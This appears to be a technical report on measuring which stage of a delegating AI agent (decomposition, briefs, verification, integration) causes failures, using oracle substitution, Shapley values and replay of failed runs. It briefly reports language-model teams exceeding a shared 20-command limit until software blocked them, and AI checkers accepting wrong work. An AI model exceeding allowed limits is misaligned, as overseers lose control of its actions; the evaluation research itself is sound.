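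Because *f* has a large effect, the experimenter needs enough wrong work to measure it precisely. If *f* is measured as 0.1 on 100 wrong lists, the true *f* could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.16. Success with unlimited retries would then be between 0.71 and 0.91.

### Hard tasks and repeated mistakes

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes retries less effective than the formula suggests. Suppose the worker succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so that the average *p* is still 0.3. The agent gets a right result on 93% of the feasible tasks, but on the impossible ones it keeps sending work back until it accepts something wrong. Overall success is 47%, not 79%. A perfect checker would raise success only to 50%, but the agent would then leave the impossible tasks unfinished instead of delivering a wrong answer on every one.

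*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that wrote short programs until one passed a set of tests. Some wrong programs passed, which limited accuracy however many times a model retried. For many weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt. Programs that passed only after many attempts were also more likely to be wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and the remaining tasks were hard ones on which a passing program was often wrong.

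An agent may therefore do better to give up early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, all four models they examined did best with five attempts or fewer, even though making an attempt carried no penalty. With a higher penalty, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

Iyengar's newer analysis measures the effect of unequal difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. These figures assume a perfect checker, so the whole shortfall comes from the worker.

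Adding a second worker helps only if it fails on different tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their success rates on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them would have added 5 percentage points if their failures had been independent, but it added 1.6.

Checkers repeat their mistakes too. In the extreme case, the worker returns the same list and the agent reaches the same verdict on every attempt. Success in the running example then stays at 0.27 however many times the agent retries. With a perfect checker, it would stay at 0.30.

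Adding more checkers doesn't help when they all make the same mistakes. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, where a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised *s* from 0.931 to 0.955 and *f* from 0.507 to 0.534. Because *f* rose by a larger factor than *s*, the extra verdicts barely changed success. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. There the majority vote lowered *f* by a quarter, raised *s* by 7%, and added 4.8 points to success when the judges had 64 candidate answers to choose from.

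Average values of *s* and *f* can also give wrong predictions, because judges err more on some tasks than on others. When Iyengar used the average rates for GPQA, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points instead of 4.8. Calculating success separately for each task and then averaging gave 4.6. An experimenter with a stock of price lists should likewise estimate the rates separately for easy and hard shops before predicting the gain from retries.

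### Replacing the checker

To measure the substitution gain for verification, the experimenter replaces each of the agent's decisions to accept or reject with the oracle's. Both arms must have the same limit on attempts per subtask. A perfect checker will still use more attempts, because it rejects every wrong list. With no limit, the agent in the example uses an average of 2.9 visits per accepted list, and a perfect checker would use 3.3.

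The oracle should report only whether the work is correct. If it adds that the bread costs 1.19, not 11.90, it has done part of the worker's job. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how much such explanations can add. They had GPT-4 solve puzzles and check its own solutions, then replaced its checks with a program that always judged correctly. One puzzle was Blocksworld, in which the solver plans how to rearrange stacked blocks. GPT-4 solved 55% of these puzzles when it checked itself, 60% when the program reported only whether a plan was right, and 87% when the program also identified the first error. Most of the 32-point gain depended on the explanation. However, GPT-4 solved 68% without any feedback when it was asked the same question up to 15 times and the program picked out a correct plan.

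Two years ago, this experiment was strong evidence that models could not check their own work. On a graph-colouring puzzle, self-checking lowered success from 16% to 2%, because GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct solutions it checked. The evidence had changed by December 2025, when Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*.

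| Puzzle and model | No checking | Model checks itself | Perfect checker with explanations | Substitution gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 37% | 35 |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% | 32 |
| Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 6.0 |
| Larger Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 13.2 |
| Hard grid navigation, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 8.8 |

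When Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, its score on the smaller Blocksworld puzzles rose to 89.3%, close to that of the perfect checker. The improvement over GPT-4 came partly from the checking instructions, which Bohnet and colleagues made much more careful. They told the model to go through the plan action by action, test whether the rules allowed each one and write down the resulting position. In a separate test on the larger puzzles, self-checking with these full instructions raised the success rate to 79.5%. With only a general request to verify the plan, it reached 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% of plans that were right at the first attempt. A low verification score may therefore result only from a lack of instructions on how to check.

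In both studies, the same model did the work and checked it, without any delegation. The puzzles also have exact rules that fit into the prompt. A worker's price list can't be checked against rules like these, because nothing in the list shows that the worker went to the wrong shop.

### A check that added 1.5 points

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives a rare full count of what a checker caught and missed in a commercial product, Leni, which edits spreadsheets. The worker is a model, Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the changes. A standard office program then recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the new values with the client's instructions. If the small model flags a problem, Opus tries to repair the spreadsheet.

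Leni completed 365 of 400 benchmark tasks, or 91.25%. Opus alone, with a minimal prompt, scored 80.25%. Better prompts and surrounding software raised this to 89.75%, and the checking step added the last 1.5 points, or six tasks. The checker ran on 397 tasks.

| | Spreadsheet was right | Spreadsheet was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Checker objected | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

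The checker accepted every correct spreadsheet, so *s* = 1, but it also accepted 32 of the 40 wrong ones, so *f* = 0.8. With only 40 wrong spreadsheets, the true *f* could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.9. The checker added little, partly because it missed most of the wrong spreadsheets and partly because 90% of all the spreadsheets were already correct.

The same table allows a rough estimate of the substitution gain. A perfect checker would have objected to all 40 wrong spreadsheets. If Opus had repaired the other 32 as often as it repaired the 8 that were flagged, it would have rescued 24 more tasks and raised the score by a further 6 points. Removing the check would lower the score by 1.5 points. The estimated gain could be too high, because errors that are hard to see may also be hard to repair.

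Dastidar also had Opus do the comparing instead of the small model, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This agrees with what Lu, Teehan and colleagues found about models that check themselves. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single run, the difference is only four tasks, and the small model was both independent of Opus and specially trained for the job. A third arm, with a checker from another company without that special training, would separate the two explanations. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Leni, and nobody outside it has repeated the tests.

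### Giving the agent correct parts

To test integration, the all-but-one arm gives the agent a correct result for every subtask. In the price survey, the agent receives twelve correct price lists and has to report which side of town is more expensive and by how much. A program can compute the right answer from the same lists, so the experimenter can run hundreds of trials without sending anyone to a shop.

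The lists should be as untidy as the ones workers return. If a shop had no eggs, its list should include that fact, and the agent should have to adjust the total. If the experimenter tidies the lists first, they have done part of the integration for the agent.

The lists must also contain everything the answer depends on. If a worker reports only a total and doesn't mention the missing eggs, no agent can correct for them. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested this by asking a model which version of a shared setting was current, given a log of the changes that three teams had made and undone. The model answered all 40 questions correctly when the log was complete. When Heng hid the last event, three different histories produced the same log, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, where guessing would give about 13. Longer reasoning, extra reviewers and majority votes didn't help significantly.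 Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. An agent that fails an integration test may have lacked a fact, so the experimenter should first confirm that a person or a program can get the answer from the same material.

An older line of research tests whether models that know the parts of an answer can combine them. In 2022, Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models questions that combined two facts. The models often got the combined question wrong even when they could answer each half separately, which the researchers called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports the gap in newer models too. In one of its tasks, a model must give the birth year of a book's author, which combines who wrote the book with when that person was born. Suppose a model answers both halves correctly for 80 of 100 books, but gives the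 right year for only 60 of those 80 when asked directly about the book. The gap is then 20 books in 100, and the model combines the facts correctly 75% of the time when it knows both.

The compositionality gap is an imperfect measure of integration because the model has to recall an intermediate answer, such as an author's name, while a delegating agent is given its workers' results. If the prompt included the author's name, the model would only need to answer the second question, which it has already shown it can do.

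No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a delegating agent the correct result for every subtask and then score what it assembles from them. Li and colleagues came closest by giving a coding agent all five kinds of correct information, but the agent still had to write the repair and had no workers' results to combine.

### A judge's rating of integration

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests integration differently, by having a language model rate it. The benchmark has 400 tasks in which a lead agent must create other model agents, give them work and combine what they return. The lead agent can't use tools or answer by itself. The judging model reads the record of each run and rates how well the lead agent decomposed the task, delegated the pieces and aggregated the results. Aggregation received the lowest ratings overall, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The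 drop was largest in writing long surveys of several papers and filling in large tables from web searches.

These ratings suggest where to look, but they don't come from a substitution. The judge rated aggregation in runs where the other agents may have returned wrong or incomplete work, so aggregation could get a low rating because half the rows of the final table never arrived. The ratings also don't measure how many more tasks would succeed if aggregation were perfect.

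The table-filling tasks would make a good integration test. GPT-5.4, the strongest lead agent in the study, scored 38.67 out of 100 on them. An experimenter could replace the other agents' reports with correct ones in the same format and have GPT-5.4 build the table again. A score of 95 would mean that almost all of the loss came from search and delegation, while a score of 45 would mean that aggregation was the main problem, which would agree with the ratings.

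### Correct parts, wrong whole

Results that are individually correct can still be wrong when combined. Suppose the northern workers collect their prices on Monday, the southern workers collect theirs on Friday, and a national chain cuts its prices in between. Each list matches its photographs and passes verification, but the comparison measures the price cut as well as the difference between north and south.

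Heng's study is about failures of this kind in teams of language models. In one experiment, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. When teams were shown a running count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. When the software refused the 21st command, no team could exceed the limit, and the teams made as much progress on the task as before.

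Five runs per arm are too few to show whether the running count helps a little. Exceeding the 20-command limit is arguably a failure of decomposition rather than integration, because a plan that gave each agent its own share of the commands would have prevented it.

Another of Heng's experiments is closer to integration. Agents that each saw only part of the material had to merge several catalogues by marking which entries referred to the same thing. In 9 of 40 merges, a chain of links implied that two different entries in one catalogue were the same. Checking the catalogues two at a time never revealed this error, because each pair was consistent. Checking all the links together revealed all nine errors, and repairs removed them but made the merged catalogues somewhat worse in other ways.

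Unit errors can go unnoticed in the same way. In Heng's illustration, three agents record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If one agent uses 25 millimetres to the inch instead of 25.4, its conversion looks plausible by itself, but a length of 1 metre that passes through all three agents comes back as 1.016 metres.

An integration test should therefore include sets of results that are each correct but can't be combined as they stand. In the price survey, some sets could mix collection dates, and others prices per kilogram with prices per pack. The agent passes if it converts what it can and reports what it can't compare. The experimenter should score these sets separately, because an agent that adds up matching lists perfectly may still fail on every set that needs a correction first.

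## Dividing responsibility when stages interact

In the worked example with four independent stages, the four substitution gains add up to 0.440. Perfecting all four stages together raises success from 0.302 to 1, a gain of 0.698, so the separate gains account for less than two thirds of the total.

The missing part consists of tasks on which more than one stage fails. A one-oracle arm rescues a task only if the repaired stage was the only one that failed. Exactly one stage fails on 44.0% of tasks, two fail on 21.4%, three on 4.0% and all four on 0.2%. If the agent forgets the southern shops and writes a vague brief, neither an expert's plan nor an expert's brief alone saves the price survey. To find out how much such tasks matter, the experimenter has to perfect several stages together.

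### All sixteen combinations

Each of the four stages can be made perfect or left to the agent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A full factorial design gives each combination its own arm. The success rates in the worked example are as follows.

| | Agent verifies and integrates | Perfect verification | Perfect integration | Both perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decomposes and writes briefs | 0.302 | 0.378 | 0.336 | 0.420 |
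| Perfect decomposition | 0.504 | 0.630 | 0.560 | 0.700 |
| Perfect instruction writing | 0.432 | 0.540 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Both perfect | 0.720 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

The table contains the baseline, the four one-oracle arms, the four all-but-one arms and the arm with all four stages perfect. The other six arms each have exactly two perfect stages and show directly how two repairs combine.

Two stages interact if the effect of fixing one depends on the state of the other. Perfect instruction writing raises the success rate by 0.130 when decomposition is left as it is, and by 0.216 when decomposition is also perfect. The difference, 0.086, measures the interaction and equals the share of tasks on which both of these stages fail and the others succeed. Neither stage influences the other in this example, and they interact only because a task needs both to succeed.

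The answer also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. Perfect decomposition multiplies success by 1.67 in every column, whether or not the briefs are perfect, so an experimenter who compared ratios would find no interaction.

Interactions are harder to measure than single gains because each estimate combines four arms. With 200 different tasks in each arm, the standard error of the 0.086 interaction is about 0.067, and the experimenter would need roughly 950 tasks per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it.

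However, the sixteen arms need only four rounds of shop visits if the agent never sends work back. Workers follow the same briefs in all four arms within a row of the table, so those arms can share price lists. Testing one stage at a time needs three rounds. For 200 tasks with six workers each, the full design therefore costs $120,000 instead of $90,000 at RentAHuman's median rate. If the agent can ask for corrections, the arms with perfect verification also need new visits.

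### Averaging over every order of repair

The gain from repairing a stage depends on which stages were repaired before it. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging the stage's gain over all possible repair orders. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) dates the idea to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on games in which players form coalitions. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Here, the players are stages, and a coalition is the set of stages that are already perfect.

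Four stages can come in 24 orders. For verification, they give the following results.

| Already perfect when verification's turn comes | Orders | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.076 |
| Decomposition | 2 | 0.126 |
| Instruction writing | 2 | 0.108 |
| Integration | 2 | 0.084 |
| Decomposition and instruction writing | 2 | 0.180 |
| Decomposition and integration | 2 | 0.140 |
| Instruction writing and integration | 2 | 0.120 |
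| All three others | 6 | 0.200 |

The average over the 24 orders is 0.132. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the success rate when the stages in the set *S* are perfect, and there are *n* stages, the Shapley value of stage *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The second bracket is the rise in success, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the stages in *S* come before *i*.

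| Stage | Substitution gain | Shapley value | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.202 | 0.294 | 42% |
| Instruction writing | 0.130 | 0.208 | 30% |
| Verification | 0.076 | 0.132 | 19% |
| Integration | 0.034 | 0.063 | 9% |
| Total | 0.440 | 0.698 | 100% |

The Shapley values add up to the whole gap. In this example, they split each failed task equally among the stages that failed on it. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the method to credit models that work together, lists four conditions that together hold only for the Shapley value: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never changes any outcome gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

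These conditions make the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide responsibility for the gap, but the stage with the highest value isn't always the best one to repair next. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, fails on 50% because both its plan and its brief are bad, and fails on the other 20% only because it accepts wrong work. The Shapley values are 0.25 for decomposition, 0.25 for instruction writing and 0.20 for verification. A developer who can repair only one stage should still choose verification, because that would raise the success rate from 30% to 50%, while repairing either of the other stages alone would not raise it.

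### Either repair, or both

Testing one stage at a time can mislead. For example, an agent's brief might not specify the size of a milk carton, and its checks might miss a worker's report of the wrong size. A better brief would prevent the error and a better check would catch it, so either repair is enough.

| | Agent verifies | Perfect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes briefs | 0.4 | 0.8 |
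| Perfect briefs | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each one-oracle arm shows a gain of 0.4, but using both oracles also gains only 0.4, so adding the two gains overstates the combined effect as 0.8. Starting from the perfect system instead makes both stages look unimportant, because handing either one back to the agent doesn't lower the score. Leave-one-out attribution undervalues agents that can cover for each other for the same reason.

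The second agent plans visits only to northern shops, and when it combines the lists, it averages all the prices instead of comparing the two sides of town. Given a good plan, it also collects southern prices, but it still averages them with the rest. Good integration doesn't help if the plan stays the same, because the agent has no southern prices to compare with the northern ones.

| | Agent integrates | Perfect integration |
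|---|---|---|
| Agent decomposes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Perfect decomposition | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both substitution gains are zero, and a developer who looked only at them would abandon two repairs that together double the success rate.

All four stages in these two tables have a Shapley value of 0.2, even though the developer should make one repair in the first case and two in the second. The experimenter should therefore publish the success rates of all the arms along with the Shapley values. If sixteen arms are too many, the experimenter can run ten: the baseline, the four arms with one oracle, the four with all but one, and the arm with all four. If a stage's oracle raises the success rate much more when it is added to the baseline than when it is added last, or the reverse, that stage must interact with at least one other.

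*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that behaves like the second agent. One module finds an entry in a table of 200, and another answers the question in it, which is always a small sum that depends on whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11. With GPT-4o mini in both modules, the system answered nothing correctly, and replacing the model in either module alone didn't help. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet finding the entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro answering, it got every question right. A search that changed one model at a time and kept only improvements never moved past the starting pair. The task is artificial and the models are old, but this kind of search can fail the same way on other tasks and with newer models.

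Apparent interactions can also be due to chance. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent's prompt. In one run on 100 questions, adding instructions for structured reasoning lowered a small Llama model's score by 0.068 when the prompt already included only tool use, but raised it by 0.094 when the prompt included tool use, planning and reflection. Over ten repeated runs, the loss with tool use alone averaged only 0.018, and the score with all four additions averaged 0.170, compared with 0.254 in the first run. The reversal may therefore be mostly noise, and an experimenter who searches 32 combinations for surprising pairs should repeat the tests of any that turn up.

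### Repairing an image captioner

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used people to repair each component of a program that writes captions for photographs. The program's visual detector lists the objects and activities it recognises. A sentence generator turns the list into 500 possible captions without seeing the photograph. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

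For 1,000 photographs, workers on Mechanical Turk corrected the detector's list, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The workers who removed captions didn't see the photographs. Other workers then rated the final captions.

| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
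| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Sentence generator | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The program's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The complete set of repairs, which cost a modest $1,850, showed that they would have worked on the wrong component first.

The gains from repairing each of the three components alone add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing them all together. The components may still interact, since interactions in opposite directions can cancel in the total. Nushi and colleagues report five of the eight possible combinations of repairs but omit the three pairs, which are needed to calculate Shapley values.

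Individual photographs show why the pairs would matter. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed the blender with a low score of 0.57, the sentence generator had put it in an unlikely sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, because all three components were partly at fault and nobody could say how much each contributed. For another photograph, the detector had correctly listed a horse, but the generator gave the scene such a low probability that none of its sentences described it, so a perfect detector or reranker could not have helped. Only 80.8% of all photographs had a satisfactory caption among the top ten, which limits what the reranker can achieve without better sentences.

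Some repairs made the output worse, so monotonicity failed. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the generator, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, and one of the new captions described a woman "holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, compared with 68.0% from correcting both. The 0.7-point drop and the 1.1-point gap each amount to about ten photographs in a thousand and may be chance, but the teddy bear example shows that a correct list can produce a worse caption.

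### Improvements that survive retraining and still do harm

Problems like the teddy bear can't always be fixed by retraining the later components to use the better input. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that an improvement that makes one component better by its own test can make a later component worse, even after the later one has been retrained. They call such an improvement self-defeating.

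Their proof of concept is a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras. One model estimates distances, and two others use its estimates to find the cars and the pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained the distance model with a different objective, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After they retrained the detectors, average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one car detector and from 34.42 to 27.64 for the matching pedestrian detector.

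To explain such results, they split the later component's avoidable error into three parts:

- Upstream error remains even if the later component makes the best possible use of its input. The new distance model was better for nearby objects and worse for distant ones, and most cars were far away.
- Approximation error arises when the later component is too simple to make that best use. A detector that can only draw straight boundaries may do worse if better input needs a curved one.
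- Estimation error arises when the later component could learn the right rule but has too few or too noisy examples to find it.

An upgrade can reduce the first part and increase one of the others. Wu and colleagues think this happened with pedestrians. Their test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better, but the detector had also trained on pedestrians farther away, where the estimates were noisier. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the upgrade raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

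A component that receives input from two others can also benefit from errors that cancel. Suppose the price survey's brief mistakenly asks for prices before tax, but the agent adds tax when it combines the lists, so the totals are right. If an expert corrects the brief to ask for shelf prices, which include tax, the totals become wrong because the agent still adds tax. An experimenter would measure a negative substitution gain for instruction writing, even though the expert's brief was better.

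Language-model agents usually aren't retrained between arms, so their later stages have even less opportunity to adjust. This may be why the detailed guide lowered success in τ²-Bench when the agent already had a perfect plan. Experimenters should report a negative gain rather than round it up to zero, especially because bounds that assume monotonicity may no longer hold.

### Testing upgrades in every combination

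Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran all sixteen arms on language-model agents in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, using a method they call ShapleyFlow. Their agent has four components: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Planning resembles decomposition, and reflection, which looks for the cause of a problem, is related to verification. The agent doesn't delegate, so reasoning and action cover the work a worker would do.

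Yang and colleagues started with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in every component. They then replaced it with a second model in every combination of components, and repeated this for nine models on more than 1,500 tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems.

| Upgraded components | Neither action nor reflection | Action | Reflection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
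| Neither planning nor reasoning | 21.6% | 58.8% | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| Planning | 18.4% | 63.2% | 21.2% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 69.6% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Both | 42.0% | 78.0% | 41.6% | 84.4% |

The gains from upgrading each stage alone add up to 50.4 points, while upgrading all four together adds 62.8. Shapley values divide the full gain into 39.8 points for action, 17.7 for reasoning, 3.1 for reflection and 2.1 for planning.

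Upgrading reflection alone changed nothing, but it added 10.4 points once reasoning and action had been upgraded. Testing upgrades only one at a time would have missed this effect. A better diagnosis of an error presumably doesn't help much if the agent can't carry out the correction. Upgrading planning alone lowered success by 3.2 points, though Yang and colleagues mistakenly describe this as an improvement. The drop is eight problems out of 250 and could be chance.

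The most valuable upgrade varied with the task. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning accounted for 45.8 of the 59.8 points gained on operating-system tasks, while action accounted for most of the gain in mathematics and theorem proving. Reflection had a low value in almost every case.

Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to build mixed agents, choosing the model with the highest value for each component. The mixed agents beat the best single model in four of seven task areas, tied in two, and lost in mathematics, scoring 83.8% against 86.6%. Such a loss can happen because each value comes from tests that combined one model with Llama, so the values don't measure how well two strong models work together.

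### A stronger model is not an oracle

The sixteen arms in ShapleyFlow resemble the oracle design, except that an upgraded component still makes mistakes. With every component upgraded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 15.6% of the algebra problems. The Shapley values divide up only the difference between two models, so they don't divide those failures among the components. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the starting model on robot tasks, the values changed, although about 85% of the pairwise rankings between models stayed the same.

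A low value is also harder to interpret when it comes from a stronger model than from a perfect stage. If perfect verification adds nothing in any combination, better checking can't help on those tasks unless something later hides the benefit. But a stronger model that adds nothing may be no better at checking than the old one. Reflection's low values could therefore mean that reflecting matters little or that none of the nine models did it well.

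A small upgrade also may not move the result in the same direction as an oracle. In Wu and colleagues' system, the better distance model made car detection slightly worse, while perfect distances raised its precision from 39.91 to 68.06. In Yoon and Kim's customer-service pipeline, perfecting the router helped more than perfecting any other module, but running the router on a stronger model barely changed the failure index.

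The two experiments suit different decisions. A developer choosing where to spend money on a better model should test the upgrades that are for sale, in combination if possible, because these tests measure gains the developer can get. Substituting an oracle shows how much is left to gain at a stage, including gains that no current model can deliver.

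## Finding the responsible step in a single failed run

Substitution gains and Shapley values describe how an agent performs on average. They are a poor guide to which step caused a particular failure, such as a client's price survey that came back wrong. In the worked example, decomposition is the weakest stage, and it goes wrong in 57% of the failed tasks. A developer who blamed decomposition for every failure would be mistaken about the other 43%.

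### Decisive errors and replay

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as a decisive error if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, turns the failed run into a success. When several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Replay is the experiment that checks for a decisive error.

1. During the original run, save everything the agent could see and change at each step.
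2. Choose a suspect step, usually by reading the log.
3. Restore the state just before that step and supply a corrected output.
4. Let the agent continue from there and do all the later steps again.
5. Score the final answer, then repeat with the other suspects.

Suppose the survey covered only northern shops. The experimenter restores the run to its state just before planning, supplies a plan that covers both sides of town, and lets the agent continue. If the new survey gives the right answer, the plan was a decisive error, and it was also the earliest one because planning is the first step. If the new survey fails too, the experimenter tests the briefs next. Replaying a failed run with an error corrected is the reverse of fault injection, which adds an error to a working run.

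Replay is a stricter test of responsibility than the written definition. Zhang and colleagues assume that the actions after the correction are also correct. In a replay, the agent continues on its own and may make a new mistake, so a step that is responsible under the definition may not count as responsible in the experiment.

### Naming the step from the log

Replay takes time, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could find the decisive error by reading the log of a failed run. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems that answer questions using web pages and files. Every agent in these systems is a language model or a program. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, without rerunning the systems.

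GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, which have at most ten steps, reading the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing, which finds it 19% of the time.

Accuracy has since risen a good deal. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reconstruct which step used which earlier result, then trace the error back from the final answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models.

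| Method | Model | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, right answer withheld (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Tracing the error back (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

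Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit a test set of 28 long logs. If that is its size, the best score on the long logs, 39.3%, is 11 correct, and its lead over Liao and colleagues' 19 of 58 could be chance. Naming the responsible agent is easier than finding the step, and Claude Opus 5 did it on 82.1% of the long logs. Detectors trained for the job can do better on other data. The detector in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 63.3% of cases on a different collection, where a prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro found it in 32.7%.

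Some of the remaining error lies in the labels, so even a perfect reader of the logs would score well below 100%. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the long logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In 7 of those 14, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Agreeing on where a run went wrong is also different from being able to correct it. *ReplayRCA* asked 13 models for one corrected action in each of 62 failed runs by a simulated back-office agent that worked alone. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the other models most often, on 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth in how much its corrections raised the success rate. Grok 4.7 ranked first with a rise of 51.3 points, although none of the differences between models was large enough to rule out chance.

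### AgentFail: replay in ten workflows

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared log reading with replay. Its dataset, AgentFail, holds 307 failures, of which the researchers produced 293 themselves and took 14 from users' public reports. The failures come from ten workflows that plan trips, repair programs, answer product questions and write research reports. People build such workflows on the platforms Dify and Coze by connecting ready-made blocks called nodes. A node may be a language model, a document search, a branching rule or a piece of code, so these workflows have no human workers.

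Three experts labelled the node responsible for each failure, using the same "earliest" rule. In 32% of cases, the failure appeared at a different node. In one travel workflow, the planning node ignored the traveller's time limit because its prompt didn't mention such limits, and the user noticed only on reading the finished itinerary. In more than 10% of cases, the error passed through over 40% of the workflow's length before it showed.

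A model that read the log and the workflow's design correctly identified the node that caused the failure in 46.3% of cases. The researchers then had the model propose a few candidate nodes. For each one, they replaced its output with a corrected one and reran the workflow. Choosing the earliest node whose correction led to success raised accuracy to 65.8%.

That is a clear gain over reading alone, but a much simpler rule might do as well. If the node at fault is the one where the failure shows in 68% of cases, then always choosing that node is right 68% of the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the rule works only for someone who can recognise where the failure shows. The corrected outputs also came from what they call an oracle generator, and a bad correction can wrongly rule out the node at fault. The labels rest on expert reading, so some of the disagreements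 with them may be the experts' mistakes.

A correct diagnosis helps agents fix more failures and break fewer working cases. A team of model agents repaired 16.3% of the failures without a diagnosis, 34.9% when told which node was responsible, and 66.8% when also told the cause. Repairs made without a diagnosis broke 13.9% of the cases that had worked before, compared with 2.8% for repairs made with the full diagnosis.

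### DoVer: testing each diagnosis

DoVer, short for "do then verify", treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis. Ma, Zhang and colleagues applied it mainly to Magentic-One, a system with no human workers, in which a lead agent directs other models that browse the web, read files and write code.

DoVer first splits the log wherever the lead agent made a new plan, because one run may contain several separate attempts. For each attempt, a model identifies a suspect step and uses its diagnosis to edit the lead agent's plan or an instruction to another agent. The system then restores the state from just before the edited message, applies the edit, and runs to the end three times.

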